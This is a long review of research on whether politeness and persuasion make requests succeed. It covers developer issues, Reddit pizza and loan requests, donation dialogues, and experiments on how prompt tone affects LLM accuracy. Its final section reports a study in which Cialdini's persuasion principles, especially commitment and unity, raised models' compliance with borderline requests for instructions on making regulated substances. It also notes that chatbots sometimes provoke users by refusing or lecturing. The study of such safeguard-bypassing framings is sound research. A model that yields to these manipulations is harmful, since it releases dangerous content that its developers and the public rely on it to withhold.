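| Average number of comments | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

The all-polite issues have the fewest comments and the mixed ones the most. If issues with longer discussions take longer to fix, the fixing times will follow the same order as in the real data.

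Ortu, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Are Bullies more Productive?*, accounted for more of these differences. They analysed over 560,000 comments from 14 projects and predicted whether each issue would take longer than the median to fix. Their model included the issue's priority, the number of developers who commented and the experience of the person assigned to it. Raising an issue's average politeness by one standard deviation increased the predicted probability of a slow fix by about 50% relative to its starting value. Raising the politeness of the last comment by the same amount reduced it by 29%.

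The first of those figures obscures a curved relationship. When Ortu and colleagues grouped the issues by politeness, the entirely polite and entirely impolite ones were resolved quickly, and those in between took longer. Issues in the quick groups typically involved two developers and those in the slow group four, which fits the explanation based on length. They don't claim that politeness caused any of the differences.

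In the result for the last comment, the outcome may have influenced the wording, since people often say thank you once a problem is solved. The study's measures of emotion are consistent with this explanation. "Thanks" was among the most influential words for its "love" classifier, and "sorry" for its "sadness" classifier. Issues with more love were fixed sooner and issues with more sadness later, as one would expect if developers give thanks for fixes and apologise for delays.

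The politeness relevant to how a model responds to a request is the kind that comes before the outcome, and this study's closest measures of it are the politeness of an issue's title and of its first comment. Issues with politer titles tended to take longer to fix. Politer first comments showed the same trend, but the result was not significant at the study's cutoff of 0.01 (p = 0.035).

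## Requests for free pizza and for donations

On Random Acts of Pizza, a Reddit community, everyone asks strangers for the same thing, a free pizza. Any one stranger can grant the request, and the giver gets nothing in return. Software issues, by contrast, range from typos to redesigns, so differently worded issues may also involve different amounts of work.

Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014) collected all 21,577 posts from December 2010 to September 2013 for *How to Ask for a Favor*. The community showed which users had received a pizza but not which of their requests had succeeded, so they kept only requests from people who had asked once. Of these 5,728 requests, 24.6% succeeded.

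They looked for 19 politeness features, including most of the markers from the Stanford politeness corpus, along with pictures, promises to "pay it forward", emotional tone and length. They also recorded the asker's standing on Reddit and used word lists to detect five kinds of story. They had to control for timing too, since the first tenth of requests succeeded 36.6% of the time and the last tenth only 16.9%, mostly because the number of requests grew faster than the number of gifts.

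Logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to success when the others stay the same:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of success, each x is a feature and each b is its coefficient. The odds are p / (1 − p). Of the 19 politeness features, only gratitude was significant, with a coefficient of 0.27. Since e^0.27 is 1.31, expressing gratitude multiplies the odds of success by 1.31. For a request with a 20% chance, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.3275, which is a chance of 0.3275 / 1.3275, or 24.7%.

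The table applies the same calculation to the other features.

| Feature of the request | Coefficient | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Asker has posted in the community before | 1.34 | 48.8% |
| Includes a picture | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Promises to give back | 0.32 | 25.6% |
| 100 words longer | 0.30 | 25.2% |
| Expresses gratitude | 0.27 | 24.7% |
| Story about a job | 0.26 | 24.5% |
| Story about family | 0.22 | 23.8% |
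| Story about money | 0.19 | 23.2% |
| Strongly positive tone | 0.14 (not significant) | 22.3% |
| Asker one tenth higher in Reddit's user scores | 0.13 | 22.2% |
| Story about student life | 0.09 (not significant) | 21.5% |
| Strongly negative tone | −0.07 (not significant) | 18.9% |
| Story about a craving | −0.34 | 15.1% |

The estimate for gratitude is fairly uncertain. Its standard error is 0.08, so a 95% confidence interval for the same request runs from about 21.9% to 27.7%. Testing 19 features also makes a false positive more likely. If none of them were related to success and the tests were independent, there would still be a 17% probability that at least one would pass the 0.01 cutoff that gratitude passed.

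The data also do not show that gratitude matters more than a positive tone. The two coefficients differ by 0.13 and each has a standard error of 0.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A better request for the same pizza

Althoff and colleagues illustrate their results with three versions of a request from someone of average standing. The estimated chance of success is 9.8% for a 50-word request about a craving and 19.4% if the request instead describes job and money trouble. It is 56.8% for a third version with 150 words, a picture, thanks and an offer to send someone else a pizza later.

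The published coefficients show how much each change contributes. The intermediate figures below come from adding them one at a time.

| Change | Added to the log odds | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Short request about a craving | | 9.8% |
| Tell a story of job and money trouble instead | 0.79 | 19.4% |
| Write 100 more words | 0.30 | 24.5% |
| Add a picture | 0.81 | 42.2% |
| Promise to pass on a pizza | 0.32 | 50.1% |
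| Express gratitude | 0.27 | 56.8% |

Expressing gratitude raises the chance of success by 6.7 percentage points when it is the last change, but would have raised it by only 2.7 as the first, because multiplying the odds by the same factor changes a probability near 50% more than one near 10%. In either order, most of the improvement comes from the story and the picture.

A promise to give someone else a pizza later is a weak sign that the person will do so. Among people who received a pizza, 5.9% later gave one, compared with 9.9% of those who had promised to. Althoff and colleagues note that some recipients who hadn't given one may have done so after the data ended.

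Even with all these features, success was hard to predict. On requests held back for testing, the researchers' model ranked a successful request above an unsuccessful one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model using only the features of the text did so 62.5% of the time.

### Little face at stake

Apologies, hedges and indirect questions made no detectable difference, and Althoff and colleagues suggest this is because asking for pizza in this community hardly threatens anyone's face. Requesters are doing what the community expects of them, and readers can pass over a request without having to turn anyone down, so there is little imposition for polite wording to soften.

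This explanation came after the result, but it fits Brown and Levinson's theory. It implies that courtesy should matter more when a request goes to one person, who must answer or visibly ignore it. *Can You be More Social?* (2020) examined messages that a company's service representatives sent to individual drivers who had signed up. Politer messages got more replies, even after the researchers controlled for how responsive the driver had been before. More positive messages got fewer replies, possibly because many of them were congratulations that needed no answer.

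The company also wanted drivers to complete a first trip. Politeness had a coefficient of only 0.001 for that outcome, compared with 0.038 for replying, so it may have helped to get replies but had little effect on whether drivers completed a trip. These results are also correlations, and pizza requests differ from company messages in many ways besides face. But a prompt to an assistant is more like a private message than a public post, so the weak results for politeness on Random Acts of Pizza may not carry over to text in which one person asks another directly.

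### Need and sentiment

A request can describe need credibly without being sentimental. Althoff and colleagues quote a successful request whose writer explains that his girlfriend lost her job as a server after hand injuries, that she is trying to get her unemployment benefits back, and that the rent has taken all their money. In a much more cheerful request that failed, the writer is excited that a friend is visiting and would like someone to feed the group before a football game.

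When the researchers grouped requests by vocabulary, those about money succeeded 32.3% of the time, those about jobs 31.9%, and those about friends, parties and film nights 17.0%. In the regression, stories about jobs, family and money were still associated with success and stories about cravings with failure, while neither positive nor negative tone had a significant coefficient. Being hungry and out of work seems to have mattered more than describing it in emotional language.

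The separation isn't perfect, because the story detectors count words. The list for money includes "rent", "broke" and "paycheck", but also "now", "tonight" and "tomorrow", which could appear in almost any request for dinner. Hardship also usually comes with negative feeling, so the regression has to split their shared relation with success between the two. Althoff and colleagues suspect that tone's overlap with other features, such as length and promises to give back, may hide a relation between tone and success.

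Pictures are a better example of showing need without sentiment. In a sample of about 2,000 posts, 84 included images, and 86% of those images contained evidence, such as an empty fridge or a letter ending someone's employment. A screenshot of an empty bank account expresses no feeling. It may be associated with success because it makes the story more believable, but also because people who can honestly produce one are more likely to be in real need.

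Chen and Yang (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, drew a similar distinction in a larger set of 18,026 pizza requests. Their annotators labelled a sentence about severe depression as emotion and a sentence about two days without a meal as scarcity. Chen and Yang then trained a neural network to predict whether requests succeeded on the pizza forum and two lending sites. On average, the network gave more weight to scarcity and promises to reciprocate than to emotion or politeness, and more to a request's content than to its persuasion strategies.

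Those weights are weak evidence, though. They indicate how much the network used each kind of sentence, not whether that kind helped or hurt a request's chances. The network's best version also predicted the outcomes of pizza requests with only 67.8% accuracy. In the full set, 30.1% of requests succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been right about 70% of the time.

### Whether the wording caused the success

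Althoff and colleagues say they cannot claim a causal relationship. People who express gratitude in advance may also tell more convincing stories, and counting words about jobs and money would miss much of that difference.

*Examining the Ordering of Rhetorical Strategies in Persuasive Requests* (Shaikh, Chen and colleagues, 2020) analysed 49,855 loan requests from a Reddit community where people borrow money from strangers, usually with interest. About 48.5% of the requests succeeded. The success rate was 82% for requests that ended with two polite sentences and 31% for those with three consecutive sentences of concrete detail, such as the amount and the reason for borrowing.

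The researchers then edited 974 weak requests that contained passages made up mostly of concrete detail, and had their model predict the outcome again:

| Edit | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Add a strong ending, usually polite | 11% |
| Delete the weak passage | 43% |
| Delete the weak passage and add a strong ending | 42% |

Adding the ending made no difference to the model's prediction, with or without the weak passage. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people who close politely probably put more effort into the rest of the request. No lender saw the edited versions, and the model is a mediocre predictor, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond. But it shows that a model trained on human requests can associate polite endings with success in the original data and still not raise its prediction when someone adds one to a weak request.

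Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, set out what researchers would need in order to estimate the effect of polite wording from existing text. They imagine telling writers to be polite while everything else about their messages stays the same. To estimate that effect without running the experiment, three conditions must hold:

- The text must contain everything that affects both how polite it seems and what happens next, so that the researchers can adjust for it.
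- Readers must recognise politeness when writers intend it.
- Polite and impolite wording must both be possible for every kind of content.

The pizza study comes closer to meeting the first condition than recordings of family dinners do, because a potential giver knows little about the asker beyond the post and their Reddit history. But the regression adjusts for only a few features of the text and omits most of what makes a story persuasive.

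Errors in detecting politeness create a different problem. Pryzant and colleagues prove that, if the effect has the same sign in every text and the detector is better than chance, such errors make the effect look smaller. When the effect and the error rates are also the same across texts, the relation is:

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Here e₀ is the share of texts labelled polite that readers don't find polite, and e₁ is the share labelled not polite that readers do. Suppose e₀ is 10%, e₁ is 20% and apologising really raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. The estimate would be 3.5 points, which is harder to distinguish from zero. Some of the 18 politeness features without a significant result may therefore have small effects that the word-based detectors obscured. Confounding can push an estimate in either direction, so the true effect of gratitude could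 still be smaller than its estimate.

### Requests without their outcomes

A language model can learn a link between gratitude and success only if its training text shows which requests succeeded, and the text on Random Acts of Pizza often doesn't. *Pizza Request Dataset* (2014), Althoff and colleagues' notes to the 5,671 requests they released, describes a badge beside the usernames of people who have received a pizza. The badge is a small picture, so a copy of the page's text could easily omit it.

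Some askers edited their posts to say that a pizza had arrived and to thank the giver. The researchers removed these edits as far as they could, so that thanks for a pizza would not count as gratitude in the request. A language model trained on the posts with these edits included could learn a stronger relation between gratitude and success than the regression found, because the edits express gratitude for a pizza already received.

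The way developers prepare Reddit text can also separate a request from its outcome. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens, 80 billion of them from Reddit. Its creators trained small models on three formats of the Reddit data: separate posts and comments, partial threads, and full threads. They chose separate posts and comments because that format gave the best benchmark results. A request for pizza and a comment offering one would therefore end up in different documents.

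The length filters would remove many of these exchanges anyway. *Dolma* dropped opening posts under 400 characters, comments under 500, and comments with fewer than three votes. The median pizza request has 74 words, or roughly 400 characters, so the length filter might remove about half of the requests. It would also remove nearly every comment that simply offers to send a pizza.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more recent corpus that uses synthetic question-and-answer "flashcards" made from Reddit text. These make up 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens selected for "midtraining", a stage after the model's main pretraining. Flashcards probably preserve facts better than they preserve who asked for a favour, how politely, and whether anyone agreed. These two cases show that a public exchange can lose its outcome before a model trains on it, but not how much models learn from Reddit requests overall,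 because other developers may keep whole threads and general web crawls may also include copies of Reddit pages.

### Asking for a donation

Conversations contain both a request and its answer. In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues paired online workers for 1,017 typed conversations and randomly made one person in each pair the persuader. The persuader received tips and had to convince the other person, the persuadee, to give part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. The persuadee knew only that they would talk about a charity. Afterwards each entered a donation privately, and 54% of persuadees gave something.

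Wang and colleagues labelled the persuaders' strategies in 300 conversations and related them to whether the persuadee donated. Appeals to emotion, which included sad stories and attempts to provoke empathy, anger or guilt, had a coefficient of 0.03, and appeals to the charity's credibility had one of −0.11. Neither was significant. The only strategy with a significant coefficient was practical information about how to donate (0.31). They point out that the causation could run the other way, since people who already want to give are more likely to ask how.

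They also found that emotional appeals worked better on more extroverted people. But they tested 50 combinations of five personality traits and ten strategies, and two or three of those would be expected to pass the 0.05 cutoff by chance.

In *Keeping Up Appearances*, Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020) labelled 296 of these conversations by their effects on face, using a scheme of eight face acts that Soubki and colleagues later adapted for Wikipedia. Because the persuader represents the charity, praising the charity raises the persuader's positive face. Telling the persuadee that any amount is welcome eases the threat to the persuadee's negative face.

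Two of the researchers did the labelling and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They counted a conversation as successful if the persuadee agreed to donate, which happened in 231 of the 296 conversations. The table gives each act as a percentage of what each person wrote. An asterisk marks the higher figure where successful and unsuccessful conversations differed significantly.

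| Face act | Persuader, success | Persuader, no success | Persuadee, success | Persuadee, no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise oneself or one's cause, state a preference | 20.0 | 23.0 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Apologise for falling short, criticise oneself | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0* |
| Compliment, agree, sympathise | 23.1* | 16.2 | 36.2* | 21.1 |
| Criticise, doubt, disagree | 0.7 | 2.7* | 4.4 | 10.7* |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 12.0* |
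| Ease the imposition | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Impose, by asking for money, time or information | 10.5 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 13.0 |
| No face act | 40.3 | 42.4 | 37.9 | 35.7 |

The eighth act, offering to help the other person, did not occur. Successful persuaders made requests and eased the imposition about as often as unsuccessful ones, but they gave more compliments and expressed more agreement and sympathy.

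Dutt and colleagues suggest that persuaders complimented people for having agreed to donate, so the compliments may have followed the decision rather than caused it. The totals cover whole conversations, so they don't separate compliments made before the decision from those made after it.

The persuadee's acts are related to the outcome partly by definition. The category for compliments and agreement includes saying that one is willing to donate, and the category for refusals includes turning the donation down.

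Wang and colleagues also found that, of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate in the labelled conversations, 88 gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised. They may have said yes to avoid an awkward refusal, then used the private form to back out. The conversations record the agreements but not the donations, so a language model trained only on them could overestimate how often persuasion succeeded.

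### Predicting the answer

Dutt and colleagues also trained a neural network to label face acts and predict whether the persuadee would agree. Its F1 score for the outcome, averaged over successful and unsuccessful conversations, was 0.67. A perfect score would be 1, and predicting success every time would score about 0.44. The network had the whole conversation to work with, including any explicit agreement or refusal, so a human reader could often have found the outcome in the same transcript.

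To see how each face act related to the outcome as a conversation went on, the researchers estimated how the network's predicted probability changed after each sentence. These are the results for the persuader:

| Persuader's face act | Change in predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Ease the imposition | +0.029 |
| Impose | +0.023 |
| Compliment, agree, sympathise | +0.004 (not significant) |
| Criticise, doubt, disagree | −0.036 (not significant) |
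| Praise oneself or the charity | −0.052 |

Easing the imposition was associated with a rise of about 3 percentage points, but imposing was associated with a rise almost as large. Compliments made almost no difference, which is consistent with many of them coming after the decision.

These figures describe the network's predictions, which could be erratic. In one conversation that Dutt and colleagues print, the predicted probability of a donation jumps from 34% to 79% when the persuadee asks whether the persuader lives in the United States. The persuadee never agrees to donate, yet the prediction later rises to 80% when they say they would rather support other charities.

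The negative figure for praising the charity is hard to interpret for another reason. Wang and colleagues assigned the roles at random, but persuaders chose their own words as the conversation developed. A persuader facing a doubtful persuadee has more reason to defend the charity, just as speakers in the kitchen recordings said "please" to someone who had already resisted. An experimenter would have to decide at random which persuaders praised the charity to separate the effect of the praise from that of the doubt that prompted it.

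## Courteous and rude prompts and the quality of answers

In Britain, 70% of people say "please" or "thank you" to AI, and some even apologise to it (Moore, 2026, *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*). The company Searchable analysed millions of anonymous messages that Americans sent to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026, and found that about a third of users had sworn at or insulted one.

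According to *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the analysis, chatbots provoked 52% of the hostile messages by ignoring instructions, giving a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstanding the request. They provoked another 8% by refusing on safety grounds or lecturing the user.

Chatbots solved the problem for 24% of users who insulted them and 35% of those who didn't. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* concludes that politeness "still pays", but people mostly swear when something has already gone wrong, much as speakers in the kitchen recordings said "please" after meeting resistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots solve 20% of problems that have already gone wrong and 40% of the rest, whatever the user's tone. If 80% of the insulting users and 25% of the others have a problem of the first kind, the success rates are:

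- Insulting users: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%
- Other users: 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%

These match Searchable's figures exactly, with no effect of tone. To test whether tone matters, an experimenter has to ask a model the same question in different tones.

### Fifty questions in five tones

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and history. They made five versions of each question by changing the opening phrase, and ran each of the 250 prompts ten times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A very polite version might open with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no opening phrase.

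| Tone | Average accuracy | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 40.4 |
| Polite | 81.4% | 40.7 |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 41.1 |
| Rude | 82.8% | 41.4 |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 42.4 |

Accuracy rose as prompts became ruder, and eight of the ten pairwise comparisons between tones were statistically significant. The increase was surprising because Yin and colleagues had found in 2024 that impolite prompts often made models perform worse.

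The gap amounts to two of the 50 questions. The significance tests compared the ten runs, so they show that GPT-4o behaved consistently on these questions, but not that it would do the same on others. If tone had no general effect but changed the answers to two borderline questions, each equally likely to favour the rude or the polite version, both would favour the rude version one time in four. Repeating the same 50 questions would then reproduce those two changes and give a very small p-value.

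Deep Research also supplied the answer key, so the scores measure agreement with another AI system, which may have got some questions wrong.

Even the very rude prompts contained a "please", because every prompt given to GPT-4o included a fixed instruction with the words "Please answer this multiple-choice question".

Tone also changed along with other features of the wording. The very polite openings were all phrased as questions ("Can you kindly", "Would you be so kind"), while two of the three very rude ones contained a plain order ("figure this out", "try this"). Dobariya and Kumar suggest that length may matter, as may perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text. A better-controlled experiment would vary the insult and the directness separately, as in these made-up openings:

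| | No insult | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "Solve this." | "You poor creature, solve this." |
| Question | "Could you solve this?" | "You poor creature, could you solve this?" |

If GPT-4o did better with both orders than with both questions, directness would be the more likely explanation. If it did better with both insults than without them, rudeness would be more likely, although the insults also make the prompt longer.

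### Larger tests

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated a 50-question test in *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title as the earlier one, and the gap nearly disappeared. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones, a difference of 0.2 questions out of 50. Neutral prompts scored lowest this time, at 80.4%.

They also took 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 subjects, and added two more extreme tones. The flattering prompts told the model that it was never wrong, and the threatening ones said things like "I will destroy you." These are the average accuracies in percent:

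| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

GPT-4o's scores for the original five tones now lie within 0.3 points of each other. The larger effects are in the two cheapest models and mostly come from extreme wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave practically the same answers in all ten runs, so the researchers compared its results question by question, which avoids the main weakness of the first study's tests. Relative to neutral prompts, flattery lowered its score by 10.4 points, threats by 6.7 and very rude openings by 3.9. Ordinary courtesy made no significant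 difference. Flattery that lowers accuracy could still help someone obtain content that a model would otherwise refuse.

GPT-5 nano scored 11 points lower when threatened, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got its best score. Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that GPT-5 nano treats hostile wording as a possible attack and diverts some of its reasoning to safety checks, but they didn't observe any such checks. The model may instead have refused to answer some questions. Their script looked for a letter in each reply and compared it with the right answer, so a refusal would presumably have counted as an error. About 63 refusals in place of correct answers would account for the whole drop. The paper doesn't report any refusals, but accuracy scores alone can't rule them out.

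In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the same kinds of openings with three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They asked 1,446 questions in six subjects, ten times each, in very polite, neutral and very rude versions. Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved them, better in five and equally well in four. When the researchers combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, very polite prompts scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than very rude ones for every model in both groups.

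Only four of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were significant, and about three would pass the 5% cutoff by chance if tone had no effect. In one of the four, GPT-4o mini answered philosophy questions slightly worse when the prompt was very polite than when it was neutral. The consistent direction of the differences suggests that rudeness may slightly reduce these models' accuracy, but the effect is too small to matter to most users.

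"Please" also has little effect. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing "Please" with prompts containing "I order" on PhD-level questions. GPT-4o showed no significant overall difference, and GPT-4o mini showed one only on the measure that used a 51% threshold for correct answers. Some individual questions showed large differences, but these averaged out. Removing the prompt's formatting had a larger effect, lowering performance by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini.

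### Politeness in three languages

All these experiments used multiple-choice questions, and those by Dobariya and Kumar and by Cai and colleagues were in English. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) asked for explanations instead, in English, Hindi and Spanish. Their collection, PLUM, has 1,500 prompts, with 100 in each of five styles for each language. Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3 each answered every prompt with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, giving 22,500 replies in total.

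Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 on eight qualities: coherence, grammar, depth, responsiveness to the prompt, continuity with earlier conversation, freedom from toxic language, conciseness and readability. The overall score is the average of these eight scores, none of which measures whether the explanation is correct.

This table averages the published scores over the five models.

| Style | Example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
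|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive politeness | "Could you please help me understand…" | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Negative politeness | "I am sorry to bother you, but…" | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Bald order | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| Positive impoliteness | "Seriously? You don't already know…" | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Negative impoliteness | "You probably do not even understand…" | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |

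The labels only partly follow Brown and Levinson. "Could you" is a typical case of negative politeness in their theory, but here it illustrates positive politeness.

A bald order scored highest in English, negative politeness in Hindi and positive impoliteness in Spanish. Only the Spanish differences were significant (p = 0.001). In Spanish, positive impoliteness was the best style for all five models and beat positive politeness by 0.086 in the averaged scores and by 0.068 in the researchers' own test. In English and Hindi, differences between styles were small compared with differences between models. The best style in English also varied by model. GPT-4o mini did best with a bald order, Claude with positive politeness and Llama with positive impoliteness.

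Mehta and colleagues attribute the Spanish result to a preference for direct, expressive speech in Spanish. Directness alone doesn't explain it well. A bald order is at least as direct as "Seriously?" followed by an order, but it scored lower, though not significantly. The rude prompts also give a model more text to respond to, which might affect any of the eight scores.

The tone of the earlier conversation made a significant difference only in English, where replies scored 0.030 higher after a polite exchange than after a rude one. The paper's headline gain of up to 11% comes from Llama, whose score rose from 0.578 to 0.639. GPT-4o mini gained 1.5% in the same comparison. Comparisons with replies that had no earlier conversation are harder to interpret, because one of the eight scores measures how closely a reply matches what came before. That may be why replies in Hindi and Spanish scored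 higher even after a rude conversation than after none.

Mehta and colleagues assume as an axiom that training on human text makes models sensitive to threats to face, and say that they don't test this directly. They did test a prediction based on politeness theory, that scores would fall steadily from the politest style to the rudest, and the data refuted it. All five models were finished assistants, so the results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

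### Questions with nothing to refuse

These experiments are weak evidence about compliance because the models had no reason to refuse. A question about genetics or American history is harmless in any tone. A model that chooses the wrong letter or explains entanglement badly has still complied with the request.

Courtesy can barely raise the compliance rate when nearly every request already succeeds. On Random Acts of Pizza, gratitude was associated with 1.31 times the odds of success. The table applies this factor to requests with different baseline success rates.

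| Compliance without courtesy | Compliance with courtesy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.92% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 92.2% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 56.7% | 6.7 |

If a model answers 99.9% of harmless questions, a researcher who asks 570 of them would expect less than one refusal, whether the wording is courteous or rude. If wording had the same effect on a request that the model refuses half the time, it would be easy to detect with a few thousand prompts. A null result on harmless questions is therefore little evidence about how wording affects borderline ones.

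The published results also leave out refusals, the outcome that matters here. Neither paper by Dobariya and Kumar reports them. Cai and colleagues measured only accuracy and suggest safety compliance for later work. Mehta and colleagues screened out harmful requests and did not score refusals separately. On their scale, a fluent, courteous refusal could score well on grammar, coherence, readability and toxicity, and lose points mainly on responsiveness, which counts for only an eighth of the total. Searchable counted messages that followed refusals, but in those cases the refusal came before the rudeness.

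### Politeness among players of Werewolf

Players in a social game have more reason to refuse each other's requests. In Werewolf, two of seven players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Players urge each other to vote for someone, and each listener has to decide whether the speaker is honest.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had copies of DeepSeek Chat play 30 games. Their software recorded the content of each statement separately from its wording. They could then replay a day of the game from the start with one player's statements rewritten in a different style. For example, adding "let's stick together on this one" made a blunt request to vote for another player positively polite. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that changed the target or dropped the reasons.

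Models can act differently when they replay the same situation, so the researchers also replayed each day without rewriting anything. Even then, 16% of the other players' votes changed. The next table adds the estimated effect of each style to that figure.

| Style of the chosen player | Votes that differed from the original game |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.0% |
| Blunt to everyone | 17.0% |
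| Positively polite to everyone | 14.6% |
| Blunt to trusted players, polite to others | 15.3% |
| Polite to trusted players, blunt to others | 15.0% |

None of the differences from the original wording was significant. After a polite rewrite, 14.6% of votes changed, and without the unaltered replays for comparison, someone might have attributed all of those changes to politeness. The styles also had almost no effect on how much players' ratings of each other's reliability changed. In an exploratory analysis, village players rated a uniformly polite speaker 0.08 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result was not corrected for the number of tests.

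The players were seldom polite on their own. In a separate set of 30 games, 88% of the statements that could threaten someone's face were blunt, and werewolves, who have the most to hide, were about as blunt as everyone else. Village players used more polite wording with players they trusted, but only 12 statements went to highly trusted players.

This is a better-controlled test of wording than the others, and it shows no sign that friendly phrasing persuades people. However, it doesn't cover the most courteous phrasing. Li and colleagues left out negative politeness because hedging would have made the speakers sound less certain, and they left out hints because only 8% clearly kept their meaning. Their main measure also counts any changed vote, in either direction. Since about one vote in six changes anyway, politeness could have led more players to vote as the speaker asked without raising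 the total number of changed votes.

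## Seven persuasion principles and restricted requests

An experiment on whether framing can overcome a refusal needs requests that models refuse only some of the time. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three models how to make regulated substances. Half of their prompts used an established technique for persuading people.

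The techniques come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the study's authors, who groups them into seven principles:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have agreed to something small are more likely to agree to something similar but larger.
- Liking: people help those they like, and praise is one way to become liked.
- Reciprocity: people return favours.
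- Scarcity: people act sooner when time or supplies are running out.
- Social proof: people look to what others do to decide what is appropriate.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as relatives.

### 126,000 conversations

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three were set to write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering.

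The researchers first asked the models about a long list of regulated substances without any persuasion. They kept the substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, and drew one from each of six categories. The results therefore apply to borderline requests, and models might be much harder to persuade on requests they always refuse.

For each principle, the researchers wrote a test prompt and a matched control of similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination 500 times:

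3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations

Jordan (2026) describes the study in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance.

Because newer models often give partial answers, another language model scored each reply on three levels: a refusal, some of the procedure without key details such as quantities, or a substantive procedure with those details. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people also rated a random sample of 70 conversations. Their ratings correlated with the model's at about 0.73, though with a sample that small the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

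Scoring errors would probably make the effect look smaller. If the scorer counted 10% of refusals as compliant and 10% of compliant replies as refusals, regardless of the prompt, a true 20-point increase in compliance would appear as 16 points. If errors were more common after one type of prompt, they could make the effect look larger or smaller.

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Dolan describes these as rates of compliance "in some capacity", which suggests they include partial answers. Some of the 16-point gain may therefore come from models giving incomplete procedures where they would otherwise have refused.

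Each of the three models complied more often under each of the seven principles, and 19 of these 21 differences were statistically significant. All three models received the same seven pairs of prompts, so the 21 comparisons were not independent. If persuasion had no effect, seven independent pairs would all favour it by chance only once in 128 times.

### Why the principles can't be ranked

The first three columns of figures below show percentages of replies and the gain in percentage points. The last two columns express the same gain in other ways.

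| Principle | Control | With principle | Gain | Compliance multiplied by | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 | 1.40 | 13% |
| Commitment | 47 | 83 | 36 | 1.77 | 68% |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | 7 | 1.37 | 9% |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | 7 | 1.29 | 9% |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | 9 | 1.17 | 20% |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 | 19 | 1.33 | 44% |
| Unity | 23 | 45 | 22 | 1.96 | 29% |

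The order of the principles depends on the measure because they started from different baselines, and the data give no reason to prefer one measure. Commitment raised compliance by the most percentage points, but unity multiplied it by a larger factor. Unity also gained more points than social proof, though social proof removed a larger share of the refusals. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking.

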